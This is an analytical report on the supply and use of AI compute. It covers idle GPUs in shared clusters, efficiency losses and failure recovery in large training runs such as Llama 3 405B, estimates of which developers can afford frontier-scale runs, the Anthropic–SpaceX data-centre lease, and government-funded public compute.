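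Better software can make unpopular chips useful. One non-NVIDIA accelerator at Alibaba had better specifications than NVIDIA's H20 but ran generative models at only 80 per cent of the H20's speed. Alibaba's engineers made the accelerator run language models up to 43 per cent faster, and high-priority demand for it grew 2.5 times.

Shanghai AI Laboratory reduced the pauses in its tests by checking the results separately, after the job had released the GPU. Together with faster loading and better scheduling, this made a round of tests up to 1.8 times as fast. Lei and colleagues had less success with pauses in services that answer users. They tried slowing idle GPUs and sending requests to fewer GPUs. Both methods saved energy but made users wait considerably longer for replies.

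### Do idle chips mean there is no shortage?

Idle chips don't show that the world has enough AI chips and uses them badly unless those chips could run the jobs of the customers whom providers turn away.

Most idle chips can't be used for large training runs because they don't share a fast network. Even Alibaba's unallocated A100s were too scattered to run a 128-GPU job under one switch. Many idle chips are also old or were designed for lighter work. Only 32 of the 756 GPUs that Lei and colleagues monitored were H100s or Blackwell chips.

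Reserved chips are often free at the wrong time. If the 10,000 GPU-hours that sit idle at Alibaba around midnight all came from H100s and were used for training at 40 per cent MFU, they would supply about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 7,000 times as much. The run would also have to stop whenever the owners needed their chips back, usually by morning.

Long contracts can keep chips with customers who no longer need them. Roman Chernin of Nebius, a neocloud, said at a panel held by The Information that startups had signed three- and four-year contracts without knowing whether they would still exist when the contracts ended. Some customers sublet their spare chips, but others keep them in case they face another long wait for more.

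The argument is much stronger for small jobs. About 95 per cent of Alibaba's idle GPUs could have taken a job that needed one GPU and eight processor cores. At Princeton, researchers waited hours for a single GPU while most of the cluster's processing units were inactive, so better sharing could have shortened the queue without new chips. Those researchers still faced a real shortage, because the cluster's rules kept them from using the idle capacity.

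Short queues can also hide unmet demand for GPUs. The median job at Alibaba waited only one second to start, but no department can request more than its quota, so demand above the quota never appears in the queue.

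## Where large training runs lose computing power

A developer that gives a whole cluster to one training run avoids most of the scheduling problems of a shared cluster, because every chip has a job throughout. But large runs often get less than half of their chips' rated speed. They lose some of it within each training step, which takes several seconds, and the rest when a failure stops the run.

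### Losses within a training step

Engineers usually combine three ways of dividing the work among chips. In tensor parallelism, several chips split the multiplications in each layer of the model and combine their results after every layer. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next group. In data parallelism, several copies of the model each process different text.

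While a chip exchanges results with other chips, it can keep calculating only if it has work that doesn't depend on their results. In *SpecInF*, Lv, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on four GPUs, which spent nearly 30 per cent of their time waiting for communication.

GPUs wait longer when they are farther apart, as they do on shared clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster that spans several buildings. Compared with the delay between GPUs in the same rack, the delay is about 7 times as long between racks and about 30 times as long between buildings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that network congestion can make a 512-GPU job run two to three times slower when its servers are chosen at random.

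Pipelines lose time because they start and finish partly empty. Suppose a pipeline has four stages and the software cuts each batch of text into eight pieces, called micro-batches. The last stage has nothing to do until the first micro-batch has passed through the other three. Each stage works for eight units of time and waits for three, so it is idle for 3/11, or 27 per cent, of the step. The general formula is:

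idle time ÷ working time = (stages − 1) ÷ (model pieces per chip × micro-batches)

With 32 micro-batches, the idle share falls to 9 per cent. Engineers can also give each chip two shorter pieces of the model instead of one long one, which cuts the idle share in the original example to 16 per cent. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues found in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) that such a schedule could speed up training by 10 per cent or more.

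A developer can't keep adding micro-batches, because that increases the total batch size, which affects how well the model learns. If the batch size stays the same and the number of pipelines doubles, each pipeline gets half as many micro-batches. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, measured the effect in *MegaScale* (2024). When it went from 3,072 to 12,288 GPUs with the same batch size, MFU fell from 59.1 to 55.2 per cent, so four times as many chips trained the model 3.7 times as fast.

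Chips in a training run have to wait for one another, so the slowest one delays the rest. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,079 ByteDance training jobs from early 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs. The researchers simulated how long each job would have taken if every chip had needed the same time for the same operation. Slow chips had delayed 42.5 per cent of the jobs by at least 10 per cent, and the worst-affected jobs wasted 45 per cent of their resources.

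These delays occurred more often because some chips had more work than others than because of broken hardware, which was not a major cause. The work was uneven because engineers had divided the layers unevenly or because some micro-batches contained longer texts. Software pauses to clear unused memory also caused delays. Better software can fix most of these problems without new chips. A few machines are slower than the rest, though. *MegaScale* describes servers that took about 10 per cent longer to do the same calculations, and removing them raised MFU by about 0.7 percentage points.

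Some operations are limited by memory speed rather than arithmetic speed. Sparse models have more of these operations because the chips must sort tokens and move them to the right experts. In *MegaScale-MoE* (2025), ByteDance trained the same sparse model on three types of NVIDIA GPU and found that MFU fell as the chips' arithmetic speed rose. The H800, a version of the H100 with slower links to other GPUs, has 3.2 times the arithmetic speed of the A100 but only 1.7 times the memory speed. A new chip can therefore train a model faster than an old one and still have a lower MFU. ByteDance's MFU was 27.9 per cent for a sparse model with 352 billion parameters on 1,440 H800s.

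### Reinforcement learning

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, all the chips generate answers, and then all of them update the model. The update can't start until the last answer is finished. If most answers take two minutes and a few take ten, many chips are idle for eight minutes.

A developer can reduce the wait by using separate groups of chips for generation and updates, and by letting generation continue during updates. But the model then learns partly from answers that an older version of it produced. Separate groups also complicate recovery from failures, because a fault in one group can stop the other. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes software that identifies which group a failed machine belongs to, isolates the failure and keeps the answers already in progress.

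### Llama 3 405B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a large training run in unusual detail. Meta trained the largest model in the family, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens using up to 16,384 H100s. The rule of thumb gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the budget in the paper.

A widely quoted total for the run is 30.8 million GPU-hours. At their rated dense 16-bit speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s each, the GPUs could have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, so the run achieved about 35 per cent of the rated speed. Meta reports an MFU of 38 to 43 per cent, depending on the stage of training.

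Large training runs lose some computing power because not all of their time goes to useful training. Meta says that more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time did, so a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of 41 per cent during normal operation would average at least 37 per cent over the whole run.

The rest probably comes from different ways of counting FLOP. The rule of thumb leaves out the arithmetic for comparing each token with earlier ones. NVIDIA includes it in a benchmark for the updated version of this model. It counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for a text of 8,192 tokens, 9 per cent more than the rule gives. If Meta counted the same way, its 41 per cent would be about 38 per cent under the rule. If 90 to 95 per cent of the time was useful, the average would be 34 to 36 per cent. This agreement makes the total of 30.8 million GPU-hours more credible.

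Near the end of training, Meta used texts of up to 131,072 tokens. The formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* implies that comparing tokens at that length takes more arithmetic than applying all of the model's parameters. The rule of thumb therefore badly understates the arithmetic in this stage, although the stage covered only about 5 per cent of the tokens.

Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B stopped 466 times in one 54-day period. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, mostly for maintenance, and the other 419 were unexpected. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78 per cent of the unexpected stops, and GPUs were the largest source. Software handled nearly all of the interruptions, and engineers had to do significant work by hand only three times.

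### How failures grow with the cluster

Meta's run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every 3.1 hours. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) says that Meta had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that figure matches the rate for all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones.

One interruption every 3.1 hours across 16,384 chips is about one every six years per chip. At that rate, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour.

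Failure rates vary a good deal between clusters, however. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a figure from Meta of 7.9 hours between failures for a job with only 1,024 GPUs, about six times the Llama 3 failure rate per GPU. Salpekar and colleagues report that a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. With eight GPUs in each server, the same rate would stop a 100,000-GPU run every 50 minutes, but they put the actual interval at that size at 18 minutes. Half an hour is therefore a reasonable middle estimate, though a new cluster could fail much more often.

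After a failure, the run restarts from its last saved copy, or checkpoint. If the developer saves too often, the pauses add up. If it saves too rarely, each failure destroys more work. A failure happens, on average, halfway between two copies, so the share of time lost is roughly:

saving time ÷ interval + interval ÷ (2 × time between failures)

The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives the best interval between copies:

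best interval = √(2 × saving time × time between failures)

| | 16,384 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time between interruptions | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes |
| Best interval if a save takes one minute | 19 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Time lost if a save takes one minute | 10% | 26% |
| Time lost if a save takes one second | 1.3% | 3.3% |

These figures leave out restart time, and the approximation is less accurate when failures are very frequent. Judging by these figures, each of Meta's saves probably paused the Llama 3 run for less than a minute, because one-minute pauses would have used up the whole 10 per cent that Meta allows for lost time.

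ByteDance has nearly eliminated the pauses in training needed to save a model's progress. In a test on 16,384 GPUs, a standard method stopped training for 13 seconds at each save. Wan and colleagues reduced the pause to 0.02 seconds by copying data while the connections between chips and servers were otherwise idle. Their software also keeps backups on other machines, so a restart doesn't have to wait for slow remote storage. They could save after every training step while slowing training by less than 0.9 per cent.

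### Restarting 100,000 chips

Restarting a very large cluster is slow even when saves are fast. Salpekar and colleagues found that connecting the GPUs to one another took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart could take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software had to load data and prepare its programs again. Finding replacements for broken machines could add five minutes if no spares were ready.

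In total, a restart took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart would leave only 8 minutes, or 44 per cent of the time, for training. The share could be lower, because this calculation doesn't include the time spent repeating steps since the last saved copy.

Meta's 32,000-GPU job spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on useful training, so it did as much work as about 31,000 GPUs that never stopped. If a 98,000-GPU job spent 44 per cent of its time on useful training, it would do as much work as about 43,000 such GPUs. That is only about 40 per cent more than Meta's job, with three times as many chips. At the March 2026 rent of $2.35 per GPU-hour, the larger job's lost time would cost about $3 million a day.

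Meta's remedy is to keep most of the cluster running during a repair. Salpekar and colleagues divided 98,304 H100s into 12 groups of 8,192, each with a full copy of the model. If a chip fails, its group restarts while the other 11 continue. When the repaired group is ready, it copies the latest parameters from a healthy group, contributes nothing to that step's update, and trains normally from the next step on.

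They calculate that this method would raise the useful share of time from 44 to 80 per cent. In every 18 minutes, the cluster would stop for 3 minutes, run with 11 of its 12 groups for 7 minutes and run with all 12 for 8 minutes. That equals 14.4 minutes of training at full speed.

The 80 per cent figure is projected from one short test and looks optimistic. In the test, all the GPUs stopped for about three minutes after the failure and for another 100 seconds when the repaired group rejoined. The projection uses a total of only three minutes, which seems to assume two software fixes that Meta had not yet tested at full size. One would remove a 45-second delay from a system that prevents sudden changes in the cluster's power use. With the measured stoppages, the same calculation gives about 72 per cent. Meta checked the effect on model quality with only 256 GPUs and found no lasting harm.

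While training normally, each GPU in the test did about 450 trillion FLOP/s. If the model used 16-bit numbers, that is an MFU of 46 per cent, higher than Llama 3 achieved with a sixth as many chips. With ordinary restarts, failures would reduce the average over the whole run to 20 per cent, so at this size they are a bigger problem than the speed of a normal step.

Another method is to give several groups of chips the same work, so that the run still has the result if one group fails. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a method of this kind on up to 600,000 GPUs. It finished training 40 to 50 per cent sooner than ordinary duplication, but the chips did two to three times as much computation as they would with no duplication. The extra computation is worthwhile only if restarts would otherwise take up most of the run.

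Some faults produce wrong numbers without stopping the chip. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two while training its Gemini models. One wrong result can spread to every copy of the model at the next update. On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, numerical errors interrupted training 37 times, and engineers took several hours to several days to trace them to seven servers. Wan and colleagues report that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool catches only 70 per cent of such faults at ByteDance.

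### How far engineering skill can replace chips

Raising a run's MFU from 20 to 40 per cent speeds it up as much as doubling the number of chips at the old MFU. Real gains are often smaller but still equivalent to adding thousands of GPUs. *MegaScale* compares ByteDance's training software with Megatron-LM, the free software it is based on. On 12,288 GPUs, Megatron-LM reached an MFU of 41.2 per cent and ByteDance's version reached 55.2 per cent. With Megatron-LM, ByteDance would have needed at least 4,000 more GPUs to train at the same speed.

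Part of this gain came from changing the model and the training method. In a smaller test on 256 GPUs, ByteDance raised MFU from 47.7 to 65.3 per cent. Running more of the communication at the same time as calculation added 6.2 percentage points. Changes to the model's design added 5.6 points, and larger batches with a different method of updating the parameters added 3.0. The last two kinds of change could make the model learn less from each token. ByteDance found no sign of this, but it tested this on a model with only 13 billion parameters.

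Engineers can also make a run more efficient after it has started. Wan and colleagues describe two long ByteDance runs in which engineers repeatedly installed faster code. By the end, MFU was 1.25 times its starting level for a dense model and 1.58 times for a sparse one. The sparse model improved more because it started with less mature software.

Developers have also become much better at handling failures. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that Meta lost 56 per cent of the total time to failures when it trained OPT-175B, an earlier model, on 992 A100s. Meta's Llama 3 run had more than 16 times as many chips and lost less than 10 per cent. ByteDance later lost as little as 3 per cent in a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. Its software immediately removes a group of suspect machines instead of keeping thousands of GPUs idle while engineers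 look for the faulty one. This often removes six or seven healthy machines too, but the time saved is worth more.

Developers have less room for improvement as their training runs become more efficient. A developer at 20 per cent MFU can reasonably hope to double it, but doubling from 40 per cent would mean reaching 80 per cent, well above even the 65 per cent that ByteDance achieved on 256 GPUs. xAI's case also suggests that skill can't make up for a very large difference in hardware.

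Other work could use some of the GPU time that training leaves idle. Lv and colleagues ran small models for users in the gaps between training calculations, with little effect on training speed in most of their tests. Their experiments used only four GPUs, and the extra models had to fit in memory that training wasn't using. The method makes the cluster more productive, but the training run doesn't finish any sooner.

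Much of the knowledge needed to limit these losses is public. Anyone can use Megatron-LM, and ByteDance and Meta have published many of their methods. A well-funded newcomer can probably avoid the worst losses by copying these methods. Further improvement takes experience with large clusters, because some problems appear only when tens of thousands of chips work together.

Even at Meta, Salpekar and colleagues could run their 98,000-GPU test only once, so they first simulated the cluster on ordinary processors. The simulation showed that one step, which establishes which groups of GPUs are healthy, would take 9 seconds. They cut it to 0.7 seconds before the GPUs were ready. A developer without a large cluster can build a similar simulation but can't check its results on real hardware at that scale.

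Companies that already have the most chips therefore have the best opportunity to learn how to use them well. Others can hire their engineers, and Meta's paper lists two of its authors under other companies. Developers that can't buy more chips at any price, including Chinese companies under US export controls, have the strongest incentive to hire these engineers.

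## Who has enough compute to train a frontier model

Having "enough compute" can mean having enough to reach a fixed amount of training compute, or to keep up with the industry's largest training runs, which grow every year. As chips improve, more developers can usually reach that fixed amount. Keeping up is harder, because a developer that stops adding chips falls behind within a year or two.

### The cost of one large run

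As of September 2025, the largest training run in Epoch AI's published estimates had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The number of chips needed for a run of a given size is:

chips = training compute ÷ (MFU × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds of training)

One H100 running at 40 per cent MFU for 100 days performs 0.4 × 989 trillion × 8.64 million, or 3.4 × 10²¹, FLOP. The run therefore needs about 146,000 H100s, or 351 million GPU-hours. At $2.74 an hour, the price of completed H100 rentals in October 2026, it would cost about $960 million. The same GPU-hours would have cost about $600 million a year earlier, when a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour, so even a fixed amount of compute became harder to afford in 2026.

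These figures depend heavily on engineering. At the 11 per cent MFU reported for xAI, the run would take 532,000 H100s, roughly the number of GPUs in xAI's whole fleet.

The price also depends on finding a provider willing to rent out 146,000 connected chips for just 100 days. If the provider insisted on three years at the same rate, the developer would have to commit to $10.5 billion, and a 30 per cent upfront payment would come to $3.2 billion.

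The rental bill covers only one successful run. If engineers abandon a run halfway and start again, the bill rises by half. Experiments cost even more. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use. That would pay for six runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the October price. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much went to final training runs.

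Staff and data come on top. The $2.7 billion that Google paid to bring back Noam Shazeer would have covered nearly three such runs.

### A moving target

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows four to five times a year, but it has limited data on closed models released since early 2025, so any figure for 2026 is an extrapolation. If the trend held, the largest run of September 2026 used 2–2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would take 585,000 to 731,000 H100s running for 100 days and cost $3.8–4.8 billion.

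The real figure could be much lower if developers used most of their new chips for experiments or to serve customers. A developer can also train for longer than 100 days. Doubling the time halves the number of chips needed but delays the model by more than three months, and rivals may already have a better one by then.

### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

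No company publishes a full list of its chips, so this estimate is indirect. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides chip sellers' revenue by average prices to get the number of chips, then splits that number among buyers. NVIDIA has repeatedly said that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts estimate each company's share.

Epoch AI adjusts these shares when they conflict with other evidence. For example, analysts had attributed about 11 per cent of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue to Meta. If that share had held steady in 2025, NVIDIA chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment in a year when Meta was spending heavily on AI, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13 per cent. Its total for the five companies is probably more reliable than its figure for any one of them, because NVIDIA's own statements limit how far the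 total can be wrong.

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, shares the rest with services such as recommendations. OpenAI owned almost none of the chips it used but may have had more compute available than DeepMind did.

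Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers in December 2025. The last two columns below compare these estimates with the two training runs described above.

| Developer | Compute in use, in H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Share needed for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days | Share needed for 2–2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
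| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 8% | 34–42% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 9% | 37–46% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 12% | 49–61% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 15% | 59–73% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 24% | 95–119% |

The evidence is best for OpenAI, which has disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from the power by assuming a mix of GPU models. The estimate for Anthropic relies partly on an internal memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. For DeepMind and Meta, the main uncertainty is how much of the parent company's compute the laboratory receives.

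Epoch AI produces its intervals by running its calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reporting the range that contains the middle 90 per cent of results. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) acknowledges that some of the inputs are guesses. The order of OpenAI and DeepMind is uncertain, but Epoch AI is more confident that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI. That confidence seems a little strong given how much the intervals for Anthropic and OpenAI overlap, although an error in converting power into chips would probably move both estimates in the same direction.

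The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 31 per cent of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. The total is 38 per cent of the compute in service if chips take one quarter to install, and 51 per cent if they take two. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together had about 3.5 million, which is consistent with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of fewer than 4 million. These totals exclude chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which might add about 25 per cent to each developer's figure.

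### Two tests, two lists

A developer can't give all its chips to one training run. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and half for research and development, which includes training. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments instead of final training runs. If both patterns still hold, less than a quarter of OpenAI's chips are available for final runs.

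Anthropic seems to use a larger share of its compute for research. Serving paying customers took at most 27 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44 per cent a year earlier, and serving free users took up to another 7 per cent. Epoch AI does not give this breakdown for the other three developers.

If each developer can commit a quarter of its chips to one run, all five could have completed a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the chips they had at the end of 2025, though SpaceXAI only barely. Microsoft and Amazon may also pass this fixed test, since they own more than enough chips, but Epoch AI knows little about the size of their own frontier projects.

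None of the five could have completed the run projected for September 2026 with the same chips, because it would have required 2.3 to 2.9 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI and Anthropic have probably passed that level, because outside forecasters expect each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, about four times as much compute as a year earlier. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

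To train a frontier model, DeepMind would need up to 1.9 times the compute it had in 2025, and Meta's laboratory would need up to 2.9 times its own. Google as a whole already owned as much as DeepMind would need, so whether DeepMind has enough depends largely on how Google divides its chips. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents and has been renting more.

SpaceXAI would need about four to five times its 2025 compute. Elon Musk plans to reach that scale. IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁* reports a target of 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and about 10 gigawatts more in 2027. But SpaceX also rents much of its capacity to competitors.

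Keeping up will get harder for everyone else. A developer whose compute triples every year, as the world's stock did in 2025, will fall behind by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 in two years if the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold annually. In an illustration by Epoch AI, if OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their chips every year while the world total triples, they will have about 80 per cent within five years. After that, they could grow little faster than chip production does.

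### The Anthropic–SpaceX lease

In 2026 Anthropic added a large amount of compute in a month by renting a competitor's data centre. Demand for Claude Code, its programming tool, had grown so fast that Anthropic's services often failed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Meta for chips, but Meta decided against providing them for the time being, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. In late March Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, visited Elon Musk at xAI's offices in California to negotiate.

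SpaceX, Musk's company, leased Anthropic a large cluster in Memphis, Colossus 1, that suited Anthropic better than it suited Grok. Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank cited by Tom's Hardware, estimated that the site had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. That mix made large training runs inefficient, and SpaceX had struggled to connect the site to two campuses more than 10 miles away, as Constantin reports. Musk gave a simpler reason for the lease in a post that Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes, writing that training had already moved to the newer Colossus 2.

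On 6 May Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would take all of the capacity at Colossus 1, which would give it more than 300 additional megawatts within the month. It doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits for paying subscribers the same day. Epoch AI rates the site at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 and about half of xAI's.

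A mix of chip types matters less for serving users, because each copy of a model can run on chips of one kind. Anthropic used the new capacity mainly for its subscribers. This probably helped its research too, because each chip that serves users in Memphis frees one elsewhere for training.

The deal grew quickly:

| Date (2026) | What became public |
|---|---|
| 6 May | Anthropic leases all of Colossus 1 |
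| 20 May | The lease expands to GB200s in Colossus 2, at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total |
| September | Reuters reports a total of $84.5 billion |
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus gives a maximum of $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, expected in December |

These totals are upper limits because either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Musk described the original deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that, according to Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO*. Under the later terms, the periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) calculates that the contracts could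 end as early as late April and late June.

The short notice period is a risk for both companies. SpaceX could take back the chips when it wants them for Grok, leaving Anthropic about three months to replace them. SpaceX could lose its largest customer just as quickly. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that an unnamed customer, which Bloomberg's source identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft mostly cannot be ended at such short notice.

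Google also rents from SpaceX, even though it owns more AI compute than any other company. *SpaceX*, by robonomics, quotes a SpaceX filing that gives the price as $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs and related equipment from October 2026, or about $11.50 per GPU-hour. Google's willingness to pay this suggests that its own chips were already committed to other uses.

By November, part of the Anthropic lease was in doubt. According to a summary, circulated on X, of a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts, the SpaceX contract would not continue past mid-2027. Neither company confirmed this. Musk answered that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite, and later said Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts.

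SemiAnalysis then told its clients that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. Sen reports that SpaceX was already offering those chips to new tenants for early 2027 at around $5 per GPU-hour, below the market price of $6.53. The 50,000 figure matches Mirae's count of H200s at Colossus 1, so these chips are probably part of the original site. CafeF notes that neither Anthropic nor SpaceX has confirmed the report.

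If the report is right, it is weak evidence that Anthropic needs less compute. The H200s make up less than a quarter of the GPUs at Colossus 1, and Anthropic has signed about $245 billion of new minimum commitments, including leases, since the end of June. Anthropic may be replacing older chips with newer ones. SpaceX's low asking price is a better sign that demand for the H200 has weakened.

### Who is left out

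Startups have trouble getting even small clusters. The Wall Street Journal reports that Arcee, which develops open models, had secured money and computing capacity from an infrastructure partner, but the deal collapsed when the partner's data centre fell behind schedule. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, complained that providers announce large projects and then cancel them or build much less. Some startups sign with providers that have poor security or unreliable equipment because they can find nothing better.

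A startup that finds a provider has to guess years ahead how many chips it will need. Noah Shinn, chief executive of the AI assistant company Instinct, has considered buying enough compute for 100 million users. If those users never came, the lease payments could ruin the company. Instinct raised $1 billion in September 2026, which would roughly pay for renting chips for 100 days for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and leave almost nothing for experiments or staff.

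This evidence comes from interviews, so it can't show how many startups providers have turned away. Several interviewees gain business when chips are scarce because they help startups find them. Most of the startups in the report want to train or adapt smaller models. A company that can't find 120 GPUs for two months faces a real shortage, but those GPUs wouldn't have brought it close to training a frontier model.

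Universities are even further from being able to train a frontier model. Princeton's 319 A100s have about the same rated speed as 100 H100s. At 40 per cent MFU, they would take about 400 years to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The university cluster of 756 GPUs that Lei and colleagues studied would take more than 50 years, even if every chip were an H100.

Even at the October 2025 low in rents, the run would have cost about $600 million, so universities could not afford it with or without a shortage. The shortage also makes academics wait longer to run much smaller jobs. They can still train small models and study models that companies release. Public computing centres could expand that work, but to reach the frontier, most would need hundreds of times as many chips as Princeton's cluster has.

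Most governments have no comparable cluster of their own either. The five companies that own 71 per cent of AI compute are all American, and the remaining 29 per cent includes SpaceX, the American neoclouds and every owner in China. Epoch AI groups most smaller owners together, so its data can't show how much compute each country has.

A country training its own frontier model would need electricity as well as chips. Judging by Colossus 1, 146,000 H100s draw about 200 megawatts, and some sites wait years for a connection of that size. The country could rent computing power abroad instead, but it would then depend on a foreign company and that company's government, which could cut off its access. Some foreign tenants lost access this way under new US rules in late 2026.

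Hosting a data centre doesn't necessarily help a country train a frontier model, because the owner decides who uses it. Anthropic says it plans to add inference capacity in Asia and Europe through Amazon. It also says it chooses democratic countries with secure supply chains and laws that support investments of this size, so other countries may not get a data centre at all.

### Does scarcity alone decide who trains?

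Even a very rich developer can't quickly buy all the chips it wants. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, enough to rent the chips for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP more than 130 times. Yet Anthropic told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded its compute. It links its 2026 growth to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months earlier, and when it runs short, it pays more per unit for short-term compute.

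Money still determines who can order chips in advance. By November Anthropic had disclosed about $900 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A supplier would be unlikely to accept a promise of that size from a startup with $1 billion. Money can therefore largely buy compute over several years, but a company that needs it within a few months may be unable to get enough even if it has the money.

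Compute also doesn't explain how the developers with plenty of it rank against each other. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged that DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic at programming tasks done with little supervision, although Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute. Meta's laboratory had around a million H100-equivalents and was still trying to catch up. Anthropic's cloud bill was only a little over 40 per cent of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, yet Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. Revenue is an imperfect measure of a model's quality, but a developer with a much worse model would struggle to grow that fast.

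Skilled staff probably account for part of the difference. In 2025, Meta offered researchers very large pay packages, and Mark Zuckerberg promised them industry-leading amounts of compute, which suggests that chips help to attract talent. A developer that loses access to chips may also lose researchers, as Google's loss of Shazeer suggests.

Data limits how much compute is useful. By the rule of thumb, a model that uses 1 trillion parameters per token would need about 83 trillion tokens to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than five times as many as Meta used for Llama 3 405B. Developers without that much text can reuse what they have, make the model larger or rely more on reinforcement learning. All of these take skill, and a developer with many chips but little good data could use much of its compute for a small gain.

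Some developers produce good models with far fewer chips, which is the strongest evidence against scarcity as the only cause. Epoch AI describes open models such as DeepSeek's as not too far behind the leaders. It also says the leading Chinese laboratories, which face US export controls, compete globally with fewer resources.

Training a model close to the frontier is easier than training the best one, because a follower can copy published methods and skip experiments that others have already run. Algorithms also improve, so 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP produces a more capable model in 2026 than it did in 2025. A developer can therefore use far less compute than the largest training runs and still produce a model that would have led the field a year or two earlier.

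## Public and pooled compute for those without their own

Training even a model well behind the frontier takes more chips than most universities and startups can get. Several governments therefore buy or rent AI chips and let outsiders use them free or at a discount, an arrangement known as public compute.

The argument for public compute has four premises: some capable people can't do their work because chips are scarce, cloud companies won't serve them, a government can get chips for them, and it can choose well among applicants.

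### Do capable users go without?

Isambard-AI, a £225 million government-funded supercomputer at the University of Bristol, opened in July 2025 and served about 1,000 projects and 4,000 users in its first year. In every round, applicants asked for more computing time than it had, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. Isambard-AI's director, Simon McIntosh-Smith, said the demand had been "pent up".

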